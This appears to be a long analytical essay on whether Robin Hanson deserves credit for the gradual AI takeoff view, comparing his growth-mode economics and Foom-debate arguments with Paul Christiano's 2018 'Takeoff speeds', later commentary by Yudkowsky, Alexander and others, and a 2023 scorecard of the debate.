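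At least one reader asked whether Hanson would have any major disagreements with the post. The reader found it more convincing than "Robin's side of the FOOM debate", but saw no obvious difference and couldn't tell whether it was the same view in another style or a different view. Christiano answered that Hanson makes many more detailed claims, for instance about things being messy and having lots of parts, which don't matter for this conclusion. Christiano disagreed with many of those claims and thought they "distract from the strongest part of the argument".

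Christiano conceded a good deal here. If the detailed claims make no difference to the conclusion, he and Hanson share the conclusion. If they distract from the strongest part of the argument, Hanson's case probably contains that part too. But Christiano didn't say that Hanson had made the argument first. On the scale applied to the main texts, this puts Hanson between "named as a debater" and "named as a source". Christiano named him as someone who holds the position. The only hint of how long Hanson had held it came from the questioner, who mentioned the old debate.

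The answer also suggests why Christiano might have left Hanson out of the essay. Citing Hanson for gradual takeoff invites readers to judge the idea along with his other views, such as his expectation that simulated copies of human brains might arrive before hand-built AI. That is a good reason not to rely on Hanson's detailed claims, but a weaker reason not to name him, since Christiano could have named him and set those claims aside in one sentence, as he more or less did in the comments.

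Readers could easily miss it there. The thread grew to 68 comments, and because both people in the exchange wrote "Robin", a search for "Hanson" would not find it. People also came across the post in other forms, such as a text-to-speech recording that introduces it as Christiano's and includes its reference to AI Impacts.

### What the regulars already knew

Other comments in the thread show that readers remembered an older version of the gradual view. One commenter observed that Christiano's "version" of slow takeoff had features "traditionally associated with" the fast view, such as a rapid transformation of society. Another thought that self-improvement might not change the shape of the growth curve, but allowed that it might be a more "local" form of improvement. The commenter put "local" in quotation marks, echoing the old dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

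They had easy access to that dispute. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, had published the 2008 debate as a book in 2013. A later reviewer complained that Christiano's essay would be hard to follow for anyone who hadn't read a lot about the "Foom debate", which implies that the essay's expected readers had already come across Hanson's side.

So the best defence of the missing citations is that the people Christiano was writing for had watched or read the original argument and could supply Hanson's name themselves. This defence works for that forum in 2018, but less well for people who joined the discussion later.

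### Alexander and the gradualist torch

Scott Alexander began *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* with a prelude headed "Yudkowsky Contra Hanson", in which he recalled following the 2008 debate as one of thousands of blog readers. He wrote that the debate has "a kind of iconic status" among transhumanists, like the Lincoln–Douglas debates or the Scopes trial. He then wrote that "the gradualist torch has passed" to Christiano, and in the same sentence traced part of the 2018 essay back to Hanson.

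Alexander gave Hanson full credit near the top of his main text, saying that some of the arguments had been Hanson's before they were Christiano's. His examples support this. He described Hanson as expecting an AI revolution like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which each invention makes others possible, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Much later in the essay, he lists the historical comparisons that each side preferred in 2021, and the same two revolutions come first on Christiano's list.

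Alexander, though, was recording the history four years after the event. He could see that the arguments were alike, but we can't tell from this whether Christiano got them from Hanson. Alexander had talked to Christiano and passed on one correction from that conversation, which was that Christiano was less sure of a gradual takeoff than someone carrying on Hanson's argument might be expected to be. Alexander reports no objection to the claim that Christiano's view came from Hanson. That is weak evidence that Christiano accepted the claim, since Alexander may not have asked him about it.

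Alexander's explanation for why Christiano replaced Hanson as the spokesman for gradualism is open to question. He wrote that Hanson's ideas seem "a bit weird now", because Hanson expected AI to start out as uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than uploading, which made Hanson's position less relevant than it had been in 2008. But by Alexander's own account, some of Hanson's arguments were still good enough for Christiano to use, so they can't all have depended on uploads. The failure of that one forecast may explain why people stopped looking to Hanson as the spokesman, but it doesn't justify forgetting that he had made the arguments.

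Hanson was also still writing about the subject in blog posts in 2018 and 2019. He was replaced only in the sense that readers had begun to pay attention to someone else.

Alexander also simplifies the view he credits to Hanson. He describes Hanson's revolution as taking decades and leaves out the rapid worldwide change that Hanson also expected. After the prelude, Hanson no longer appears in the explanation of why progress should be gradual. Alexander attributes the reasoning to Christiano and refers readers to Grace and the blogger Nintil for examples of technologies that improved smoothly.

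### Yudkowsky's comparison

The debate that Alexander was summarising contains much more about Hanson, nearly all of it from Yudkowsky. On 14 September 2021, near the end of his commentary on "Takeoff speeds", Yudkowsky wrote that the essay seemed to come from "the same hostile universe" as Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. He thought that the people taken in by it were the same sort who were taken in by Hanson in 2008, and that such people were then caught unprepared by AlphaGo, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

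He then listed ideas of Hanson's that he considered refuted, including domain specificity (AI abilities staying confined to separate fields), smooth progress in games like Go, and the expectation that a rival would already have something 90% as good as AlphaFold 2. He wrote that these ideas were "largely being exhibited again in this essay".

Anyone who accuses a writer of repeating an old argument is also saying that someone else made it first. Yudkowsky had argued at length with both Hanson and Christiano, so he was unusually well placed to notice a resemblance between their views. He also had a motive for stressing it, because he believed that events had contradicted Hanson and that every similarity to Hanson therefore counted against Christiano.

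The resemblance was loose in at least one respect. In "Takeoff speeds" Christiano wrote that people could probably already make universal AIs, which would learn on their own and eventually reach any level of ability. He said people didn't bother because such systems would be very slow and universality wasn't yet important to performance. This view is hard to reconcile with a belief in domain specificity. Yudkowsky quoted the passage and replied that he had no idea where the argument was heading.

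In another of the 2021 discussions, he wrote that Christiano and Carl Shulman, another researcher, might be doing something "sophisticated but wordless" when they extrapolated from other technologies. He expected that their readers, however, were just playing "Robin-Hanson-style reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's historical comparisons with its own. If so, Hanson's way of arguing had shaped the audience for gradualism, whether or not it had influenced Christiano.

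That would be a considerable influence, but Yudkowsky offered no evidence about who the readers were or what had persuaded them. To loosely test his claim that such people had been caught unprepared, someone looked at how much the same three systems had surprised users of a forecasting site. The tester chose the site because its forecasts tended to agree with Christiano's model. Nobody checked whether those users had ever agreed with Hanson.

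### How Christiano replied

Yudkowsky brought up Hanson more than ten times in that chat and a second one a week later, but Christiano replied on his own behalf and never addressed the comparison. He objected that Yudkowsky kept saying people with "my dumb views" would be caught out by events, and asked what better predictions Yudkowsky had made. In the second discussion, Yudkowsky imagined himself 20,000 years ago, predicting that early humans would one day reach the Moon, and said he would have met resistance from people "such as, for example, Robin Hanson, and you". Christiano answered that he didn't even expect the future to be neat, and didn't mention Hanson.

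Christiano's silence could mean several things. He had said in 2018 that he disagreed with many of Hanson's detailed claims, so he had no reason to defend Hanson's record. But if he had thought the comparison absurd, he could have said so, as he was willing to tell Yudkowsky that his models were "bonkers". Most likely, he wanted to argue about predictions and offer bets, and the history of the idea was irrelevant to that.

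Christiano still had a natural opportunity to mention Hanson on 21 September, when he argued that big jumps are rare, and become much rarer as a technology grows more important and more people work on it. He said that in machine learning, each change in system design mattered less than earlier ones had, and progress was becoming more predictable as the changes added up. This is close to Hanson's old argument about lumpiness, but Christiano presented it as his own reading of how technologies develop, in a conversation where the other party kept bringing up Hanson.

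In the same two discussions, Christiano replaces Hanson as Yudkowsky's opposite. In the first, Yudkowsky claimed that recent AI progress had landed beyond his own end of what he called the "Eliezer-Hanson axis". A week later he asked whether the world looked more like the "Eliezerverse" or the "Paulverse". He was talking to Christiano, so the change may not mean much, but later writers also framed the debate as one between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

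*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, an essay for a retrospective on the forum posts of 2022, uses Christiano and Yudkowsky to represent the two sides of a debate that has no agreed name. The reviewer calls the camps "Prosers" and "Poets". Prosers, who include most people in industry safety groups, tend to be more optimistic, give more credence to slow takeoff and place more value on experiments. In this scheme, slow takeoff is one of a set of views about how to do alignment research. Hanson would be an odd choice to represent that set, even for someone who knew that he had argued for gradual takeoff first.

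### People who took up the gradual view

A chronicler and an opponent thus made the clearest statements that Hanson had come first. Researchers who held the gradual view usually mentioned him in some other role, if they mentioned him at all.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who broadly shared Christiano's expectations, restated what each man believed several times in the second discussion. She said Christiano expected the major innovations to arrive while AI is still weak, followed by a long period of scaling up and routine improvement. She presented this as Christiano's view and did not trace it to anyone earlier, although Yudkowsky compared it to Hanson's in her presence.

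One of Yudkowsky's other partners in the 2021 discussions, probably Richard Ngo, did refer back to the 2008 debate. He wrote afterwards that, "as in the Foom debate", different attitudes to high-level abstractions had limited what the two sides could settle, and that trying to inhabit Yudkowsky's way of thinking would be more productive than continuing to debate it. Another forum member, listing points on which Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed, thought those two were at least speaking the same language, whereas Hanson and Yudkowsky had seemed to talk past each other. Both writers knew that Hanson had argued with Yudkowsky earlier, but they cited that debate as an example of how such arguments go wrong, and neither said that Hanson's side had gained ground since.

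Garfinkel had a more direct reason to discuss Hanson. In a forum exchange around 2020, after Garfinkel had recorded the interview in which he questioned the classic arguments for AI risk, someone asked him whether Hanson's critique of Christiano was still worth exploring. Christiano had described a scenario in which people gradually lose control to AI systems. Hanson had compared it with what economists know about the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who works for you to serve your interests instead of their own.

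Garfinkel replied that more thinking was needed, but that Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson had done good work in response to Hanson. They had concluded that the economic research could in principle teach something about AI risk, but that economists had studied situations very different from those that worry AI researchers, so the findings don't transfer easily. Garfinkel said he was pretty persuaded.

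The same Davidson later modelled gradual takeoff. He and Garfinkel clearly hadn't overlooked Hanson, since Davidson had helped to write a reply to him and Garfinkel had weighed it. But they were considering whether Hanson was right to criticise Christiano, and Hanson and Christiano agreed on takeoff speed.

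## The case that the new view was not Hanson's

Hanson and Christiano both thought it unlikely that one AI project would suddenly leave the rest of the world behind, but they disagreed about most related questions, including how abruptly the world economy would speed up. Those differences support a respectable case that the writers of 2018 owed Hanson little. Christiano had also held his view for years before he published "Takeoff speeds", and other people had doubted a sudden takeoff before Hanson debated it with Yudkowsky in November 2008.

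Hanson explained the rest of his position at length in an interview with Asya Bergal and Robert Long for AI Impacts on 5 September 2019, transcribed as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. The table compares what he said in the interview and in his earlier writing with what Christiano wrote between 2014 and 2018.

| Claim | Hanson | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| One project leaps far ahead of the world | Unlikely, because most innovation consists of many small advances | Unlikely, because a slightly worse version comes first |
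| Growth of the world economy | Switches within a few years to doubling every week to every month | Accelerates by stages, with a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling |
| Emulations (simulated copies of particular human brains) | The likeliest way to get human-level machines within a century | Not part of his argument |
| Time until AGI | At least a century, perhaps several (2019) | More than a one-in-five chance within his lifetime (2014) |
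| Danger | Not clearly worse than other ways the future might go | Machines may steer the future towards things of little value |
| Working on the risks now | Mostly too early | Worth doing, and his own job |

They argue differently even where they agree. Hanson told AI Impacts that most of the value in any toolkit lies in its many specialised tools, and that intelligence is probably like that. He pointed to the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, where the biggest jumps make up a small share of the total improvement.

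Hanson also answered the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, but differently from Christiano. He said that our ancestors got somewhat better at watching others, copying them, controlling their hands and making distinct sounds, until they passed a threshold beyond which culture could accumulate, and then they took off. A believer in sudden takeoff could quite easily use this account as support, since a modest improvement that crosses a threshold and changes everything is roughly what Yudkowsky expects from AI. Christiano replied instead that evolution had hardly been selecting for technological ability, an argument he did not get from Hanson.

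### One premise, opposite advice

Hanson reached his estimate of a century or more by asking AI researchers how far their own specialities had advanced and projecting that rate forward. He discounted surveys in which researchers put human-level AI forty or fifty years away. Respondents in one survey expected it to take about twice as long for most jobs to be lost as for machines to become able to do nearly everything, but Hanson thought that machines able to do everything more cheaply would simply take the jobs.

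Hanson wanted some people to work on AI risk, because somebody always has to ask whether the time has come. He thought a dozen might be enough, or perhaps a hundred if their work also advanced other subjects, such as decision theory. He was more bothered that AI risk took up so much of the attention of the few people who think seriously about the future. Building a field of AI safety in 2019 seemed to him like asking people in the year 1000 to build one for nuclear war or social media addiction. He also worried that if so many people raised the alarm early, the public would learn to treat it as fear-mongering and ignore it when the problem became acute.

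Much of this advice depends on gradual progress. Suppose AI is two centuries away on average. If it comes from a single large advance that could happen in any year, the chance that it arrives next year is half a percent, which Hanson conceded would be high enough to justify acting now. If it needs many small advances, the date can't vary nearly as much. It might take 10% more or less than two centuries, so people have time to wait.

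Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. He expected gradual progress to bring large changes sooner and leave only a few years to deal with them. Grace's reason for studying the question is closer to Hanson's reasoning. In the 2021 AXRP podcast interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, she said that people may need to prepare ahead of time if a fast intelligence explosion is likely.

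Hanson had noticed by then that opinion was moving away from foom. He told AI Impacts that more people seemed to have "distanced themselves from that scenario", but that he had not heard as many new reasons for starting work early. He didn't describe the change as people coming round to his view.

Hanson did discuss one argument for worry other than foom, Christiano's post about a gradual loss of control, but he said it wasn't a reason to start early either. At most, it suggested the consequences might be especially bad. He had read the post as claiming that the principal-agent problem gets worse when the agent is very smart, which he said the research on that problem doesn't support. By Hanson's account, Christiano replied that he hadn't been making that claim and was worried about a redistribution of wealth. This baffled Hanson, who had thought the claim was the whole point of the post.

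They also differed on how much a change of values would matter. Hanson said that every generation has had to live with descendants whose values it couldn't control, and that AI doesn't fundamentally change this. Christiano had written in 2014 that he would be sad if our descendants pursued uninteresting goals that people had given them only because those goals were easy to specify.

These differences show that Hanson did not originate all the beliefs that made gradual takeoff a reason for alarm, and he opposed most of them. But "Takeoff speeds" is about takeoff, and the claim in it that Hanson also believed is close to its main thesis. A writer who adopts a premise should give its earlier holder the same credit even if that person drew a poor conclusion from it.

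### Hanson's forecast under Christiano's test

The objection is stronger on economic growth. In June 2008, five months before the debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson published *Economics Of The Singularity* in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. He expected a "societal discontinuity" more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which seems at odds with crediting him for the idea of gradual takeoff.

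The article does contain the core of his gradualism. A complex device has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them usually does little for the whole. Larger systems have more parts and improve more smoothly, and the world economy should improve most smoothly. Hanson also doubted that a single machine could make a series of inventions by itself within a week and take over the world.

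Steady progress in technology could still produce a sudden change in growth. Hanson pictured the jobs people do as a landscape and the abilities of machines as a rising sea. If many jobs lie at nearly the same height, a small rise floods them all. He thought this would happen if the cheapest smart machines were emulations, since an emulation would be about as good as a person at most tasks. Growth would then speed up, even if the machines became no more intelligent, because factories can make workers faster than people can raise them, computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, and a growing computer industry would attract more research.

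His figures came from a paper he had first written ten years earlier. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) modelled world output over two million years as a series of "growth modes", each with a constant doubling time. In his preferred version, the hunting economy doubled about every 224,000 years and the farming economy about every 909. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years now, and would double every 6.3 years once its transition was complete. If growth sped up as much in the next transition as it did in earlier ones, output would double every one to two and a half weeks.

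Hanson joined the modes with a formula that lets a transition be sharp or gradual. If x and y are the outputs that the old and new modes would produce, total output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, this is a plain sum. At higher values, the new mode mostly replaces the old one and the switch is sharper, while at values near zero the two complement each other and the switch is slow. Hanson estimated a to be 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry.

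Two invented economies show what such modes imply for Christiano's test, which requires a four-year doubling of output to end before the first one-year doubling begins.

In the first, output is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Output doubles each time the remaining time halves. It doubles over the four years from T − 8 to T − 4, and first doubles within a single year from T − 2 to T − 1. The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins, so this economy passes the test for a slow takeoff.

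The second economy has an old part that doubles every 15 years and a new part that doubles every month, with the two equal in size at time 0. Total output is then proportional to 2^(t/15) + 2^(12t), with t in years. A year before time 0, the new part is about a four-thousandth of its size at time 0, so it adds almost nothing to output. The first one-year doubling starts at about −1.01 years. The first four-year doubling ends at about −0.05 years, when the one-year doubling is almost over. By Christiano's definition, this economy's takeoff is therefore fast, though each part grew at a constant rate and no single project ran ahead of the others.

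The first economy resembles Christiano's own picture of history. His 2017 post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40 and eventually about 20. He thought growth had accelerated tremendously but gradually, and he sketched a future in which successive doublings take 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, a sequence that passes his later test.

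The second economy resembles Hanson's picture but is more abrupt, because he expected the next transition to overlap with the old economy, as the industrial one had. In the example he plotted, a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Even with the overlap, output would not double in the four years before the first one-year doubling began. With Hanson's settings, it would grow by roughly 45% to 85% in that time, depending on whether the old economy was then doubling every 15 years or every six.

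Hanson's forecast in the magazine article could pass or fail Christiano's test, depending on the growth rates assumed. Hanson wrote that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would begin to double annually within three years of the first noticeable change. After one ordinary year, growth of 10%, 25% and 50% in those three years would narrowly pass the test, but growth of 7%, 15% and 35% would fail it. A transition as rapid as the one to farming would be even more sudden.

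Past transitions divide in the same way. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), where Kokotajlo applied the test to history, lists two apparent cases of fast takeoff. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though the records are sparse. Both cases fall in the early farming era, and the Industrial Revolution isn't among them.

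Christiano later thought a fast takeoff, by his own definition, was more likely than he had in 2018. A forum post, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, argued that AI might have little effect on total output until it was almost powerful enough to transform the world. Christiano replied that if AI output simply adds to human output, whether takeoff is fast or slow depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three each year, which is a doubling about every seven and a half months. Hanson's growth modes, which double in a few weeks, are much faster than that, but he had earlier been less definite. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list on 5 June 1998, he gave a range of one month to four years for the next doubling time, which includes both slow and fast takeoffs.

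In the same reply, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Most of that was for cases close to the boundary, and he put less than 10% on a truly abrupt jump. He still expected several things to slow the process, including people and AI systems making each other more productive, which is the kind of effect Hanson's exponent measures.

In 2018, Christiano called Hanson a central example of a slow takeoff proponent. He can't have been applying his new doubling test, because most of Hanson's published forecasts fail it. The description fits if "slow" means that no single project gets far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson has a claim to credit for that idea, but not for the doubling test or the belief that world growth accelerates smoothly.

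That belief has a separate origin, and Hanson had examined and rejected it. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *1960* starts from their work, and he wrote that most of the good ideas in the post were Christiano's. When Hanson tried the same type of curve on world output, the best fit reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10% on average, compared with less than 2% for his growth modes. That comparison favors the growth modes, which have more adjustable parameters.

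### Where Christiano's view came from

Christiano was publicly a gradualist well before 2018. He posted *Three impacts of machine intelligence* on his blog Rational Altruist on 23 August 2014. He predicted that AI would make growth at least ten times faster, that human wages would fall very far, and that human values would no longer be the only ones shaping the future. He didn't think any of these changes were "likely to occur in discrete jumps". Wages, for instance, would start falling long before everyone became unemployable.

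Christiano named Hanson in the next paragraph, which weakens this as evidence of independence. He wrote that most of the discussion was not particularly new, and that the first two ideas "feature prominently" in Hanson's speculation about an economy of emulations. He had picked up many of his other points from Carl Shulman, and most of them were much older.

This is fuller credit than Hanson got in any of the texts of 2018 and 2019, since Christiano named him as someone who had earlier held ideas that Christiano was now using. But the credit covers only growth and wages. Christiano credited no one with the claim about jumps, though he remarked generally that little of the discussion was new.

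He therefore knew Hanson's work on machine economies at least three and a half years before "Takeoff speeds", but he may still have reached gradual takeoff by his own reasoning. The history of economic growth is a plausible starting point, since he wrote in *Hyperbolic growth* that it strongly influenced his view of the future. His figures came from the economic historian Brad DeLong, whose earlier estimates Hanson had used in 1998. From much the same evidence, Hanson saw a few abrupt changes of growth mode, while Christiano saw growth accelerating through about half of history, counted in doublings.

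Christiano didn't mention Hanson in that post, but others who wrote about the same history did. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman wrote that Hanson had influenced him and was the first to study economic output, rather than population, over such a long period. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky discussed whether growth had accelerated continuously or moved between modes. He called Hanson's paper the main attempt he knew of to explore whether another, faster mode might follow.

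Roodman and Karnofsky could point to a paper containing a specific model. The expectation that AI won't arrive in one leap is much harder to tie to a document, and people in this circle often learned such ideas in conversation. Karnofsky made few or no claims to originality in Cold Takes' *Most important century rough ebook*. He wrote that a huge amount of his thinking came "at least proximately" from Shulman, Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and that specific ideas were hard to trace to specific people. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* thanks Shulman "especially for introducing many of the core ideas".

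Shulman's influence on this group is thus better documented than Hanson's. Three of its members, including Christiano, thanked him for ideas. We can't tell from their thanks whether he had worked out the ideas himself or absorbed some of them from Hanson's side of the old debate.

The case for independence is weaker for AI Impacts. Grace's 2018 argument was much closer to Hanson's than anything in "Takeoff speeds". She was already questioning the case for an explosion in 2014, but Hanson had publicly argued against it six years earlier. The 2019 interview documents direct contact between AI Impacts and Hanson, but it came too late to show where the ideas on the 2018 page came from.

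If Christiano reached the idea independently, he did not borrow it without acknowledgement. But that doesn't explain why he left Hanson out of an essay when he already knew that Hanson held the same position. Someone who works out an idea alone and then finds it in an older publication can say so in a sentence.

### People who doubted it earlier

Hanson wasn't the first sceptic of rapid takeoff either. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued against it in his book *Beyond AI* (2007) and in a 2008 paper, "Engineering Utopia". Tim Tyler, a commentator on machine intelligence, went through Hall's arguments in a talk from around 2011.

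Some of Hall's arguments sound like an economist's. He reasoned that a machine has to earn money to support itself, so it can spend only a small share of its resources on self-improvement. It would also do better to specialise and trade. A machine good at software should buy its chips from Intel, because Intel will keep improving too. Hall expected the first human-level machines to work as secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Even when a machine could do the work of an AI researcher, it would only add one more researcher to a field already trying hard to improve AI.

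Tyler liked Hall's conclusions better than his arguments. He replied that a small share of a very large income still pays for a lot of research, and that people could copy a machine researcher many times, unlike a human one. He also suggested that believers in a takeoff would count the secretaries and truck drivers as part of the period before it began.

Tyler's own reasons come closer to Christiano's. He said machines had been overtaking people in one field after another for decades, so there would be no single moment when they reached "human-level" intelligence. He didn't expect progress to jump when humans were no longer involved in improving AI, because automated programmers would already be writing most of the code by then. He added that arguments against a sudden jump don't rule out very rapid progress, which Barnett and Martin had to explain again in 2019 and 2020.

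Tyler listed Hall, himself and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as people who doubted that progress would suddenly speed up when machines reached the human level. Tyler didn't include Hanson. Either he thought Hanson was making a different argument, or people were already leaving Hanson out of such lists years before "Takeoff speeds".

Who came first depends on the idea. Hall's book appeared a year before Hanson's magazine article and the debate with Yudkowsky, so Hall has the earlier claim to the argument that a self-improving machine would gain more from trading with the world than from trying to outpace it. But Hanson was earlier in treating takeoff as a change in the growth of the world economy. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, attributed explosive growth to the supply of and demand for investment. He expected historical trends to produce it in roughly another century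 and a half, but allowed that a new technology might do so sooner.

Earlier doubters are a reason to credit more people, but later writers should still name Hanson, just as Hall still deserves credit for writing on the subject before Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky. If having a predecessor were enough to void a claim to credit, Christiano would also get little credit for gradual takeoff. Still, because of these predecessors, calling gradual takeoff "Hanson's idea" without qualification would be a smaller version of the mistake of calling it Christiano's.

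A fair acknowledgement can also be short. In the introduction to his growth paper, Hanson listed researchers who had described history as a series of growth modes, others who had fitted accelerating curves to it, several who had drawn suggestive lines on a graph without testing them, and one who had considered a sum of exponentials and rejected it. He then wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had formally modelled the whole sequence, and he claimed only that as his contribution.

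## Whether later AI progress strengthens Hanson's claim to credit

Hanson would deserve credit for arguing early against a sudden leap even if he had been wrong, because priority depends only on who said it first. Being right would give people a second reason to name him, because a forecaster who saw something that others missed is worth consulting again. That reason covers only the forecasts that events have supported, and it bears on credit for gradual takeoff only if safety researchers later adopted the same claims.

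### A scorecard from one book

In 2023 a member of LessWrong published *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a detailed attempt to score the debate. To avoid cherry-picking, the reviewer drew every prediction from the book of the debate, which covers the 2008 blog posts, a live debate in 2011 and later summaries by both men. The reviewer considered only questions on which the next fifteen years or so had produced strong evidence, and mostly those on which the two had stated their positions more than once. The reviewer awarded each question to the man whose followers would have been less surprised by what happened.

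| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Reviewer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, emulations or AI? | Emulations, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky, but weak evidence |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, once designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI project help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
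| Does progress depend more on computing power or on algorithms? | Computing power and accumulated content | Algorithms | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Yes | Much less, given the right design | Too unclear to call |
| How many insights separate AI from human level? | Many small ones | About ten, perhaps only one or two | Unclear, leaning to Hanson |

Hanson's correct predictions about sharing between AI systems came from ordinary economic reasoning. In 2008 every project that aimed at general AI had its own design, and Yudkowsky inferred that one system's knowledge would be useless to another. Hanson replied that nearly every technology starts with a wide variety of designs and then settles on one. By 2023 most leading systems used the transformer, a kind of neural network, and engineers routinely reused parts of one system in another.

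Yudkowsky had guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. Hanson wrote around 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". The deep learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network much larger than its developers could have trained without graphics chips. The computing power used for training then doubled about every six months until 2020.

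The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, and thought anything from a tie to a clear win was defensible. The reviewer was mildly surprised by how well the economic abstractions had held up. Hanson had insisted on ideas that had already made successful predictions elsewhere, whereas Yudkowsky reasoned from new ideas about evolution and the brain.

None of the three questions clearly settled in Hanson's favor was central to the 2018 texts. Christiano argued that a worse version of a powerful AI would come first, and AI Impacts argued that big jumps are rare. Hanson also has no special claim to the point about computing power. Yudkowsky was already arguing against the views of the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec on that subject in the debate, and Hanson said less about it than Yudkowsky did.

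The question about insights matters most for credit because it is the old dispute over lumpiness, and Hanson's side is close to what AI Impacts argued ten years later. The reviewer thought the world looked much more like what Hanson had described. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. A commenter disagreed and said that the first system to reach a new level is usually full of hacks that later developers strip out. They were willing to bet that within two or three years a very simple program would match GPT-4 and differ from GPT-3 by at most two real insights.

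The same question can also be read as being about how simple a successful AI will be. On that reading, the reviewer favoured Yudkowsky, who said after the debate that he had expected simple designs to generalise widely. Yudkowsky remembered arguing that people can design cars without a special part of the brain for it, but the reviewer searched the book for this argument and didn't find it.

### How firm the score is

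Readers of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* objected most to its verdict for Hanson on sharing between AI systems. One was astonished by it, arguing that two language models have no practical way to exchange what they have learned and that companies generally train each new model from scratch. Another replied that engineers can average two networks' internal settings if the networks began training together. They can also train one model on another's output, as hobbyists were then doing with GPT-4.

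Both are right about the engineering, but they are talking about different things. Yudkowsky and Hanson cared about sharing because it affects whether one project can keep its gains to itself. A rival who can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers has closed some of the gap, even if the two systems never exchange anything directly. If that counts as sharing, the evidence still favours Hanson. But only three of the five questions the reviewer called relatively easy went to Hanson, and the other two went to Yudkowsky, so a reader who reverses the answer on sharing also reverses the total.

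The importance of computing power was also in dispute. One estimate is that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a fixed image-recognition task 44-fold between 2012 and 2020, more than the price of computation fell. A commenter answered that price is the wrong comparison because developers also spent far more. As a result, the computation used in a large training run grew more than 10,000-fold. Another reader thought that researchers in 2008 would have got further with today's papers than with today's chips. That is a fair point about what was scarce in 2008, but someone who believed Yudkowsky would still not have expected companies to spend so much on hardware.

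One commenter thought Yudkowsky had the obvious advantage on short timelines and very general designs, and Hanson on computing power, heavy investment and "large projects selling their output to the world". The commenter wanted to wait until AI had developed further before judging most of the other questions.

A more basic objection is that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky made forecasts in a form anyone could score. A later reader compared the exercise to astrology, the skill of writing things that look right afterwards, and thought so much disagreement over who had won suggested that the predictions were vague. This equally limits what Hanson and Yudkowsky can gain from the review.

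### Rival claims to have won

The argument began well before the 2023 review. Yudkowsky had already written that, judged against later events, he "came off better than Robin Hanson in our FOOM debate". Besides AlphaGo Zero, he cited GPT-3, which he thought Hanson's view ruled out because Hanson had expected AI to need separate work for each kind of task.

Jotto999 (2022) objected in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky had no record of scored forecasts to support such remarks. The essay at first said that Yudkowsky had "claimed" a great record, but Jotto999 changed the word to "implied" after Daniel Kokotajlo called this unfair.

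Christiano said in the comments there that he thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on overall optimism about AI, and had looked unusually good in expecting general methods to beat work on separate fields. He called Hanson's timelines "particularly crazy". Melanie Mitchell, a specialist in reasoning by analogy whom Hanson had consulted, had told him that her field had covered 5% of the distance to human level in twenty years. Christiano tried OpenAI's public model on ten random puzzles of the kind Mitchell had worked on, and it got only one wrong.

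But Christiano did not think that Yudkowsky had an "unambiguous upper hand". He took the debate to be about whether a small group could quickly take over the world. AI projects had since come to cost billions of dollars, so he thought it was, if anything, less likely than it had seemed in 2008 that a team of nine people could do it. He thought people were now mostly asking a completely different question, whether a company worth $10 trillion could grow to $300 trillion, his stand-in for the size of the world.

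So Christiano judged Hanson right on the point where they agreed, four years after "Takeoff speeds". He still treated Hanson as one side of an old debate and did not mention any debt to him.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this. He recalled that OpenAI had about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 at GPT-3, and he expected teams of ten to keep producing some of the best work. He also rejected the picture of a company growing to the size of the world, arguing that an AI could wreck civilisation without much money, for instance with an engineered disease, and without its owner having become rich. This is a strong objection to measuring the danger by company size, but it concerns how an AI might win a conflict and does not show that one project will get far ahead of the others.

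Ten months later, another commenter, Zack M. Davis, added evidence to the dispute over team size by counting about 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view and said he had already been moving away from it. He still expected many small groups to stay within a year of the leaders, and thought AI coding tools might soon let a small, well-organised team beat much larger companies.

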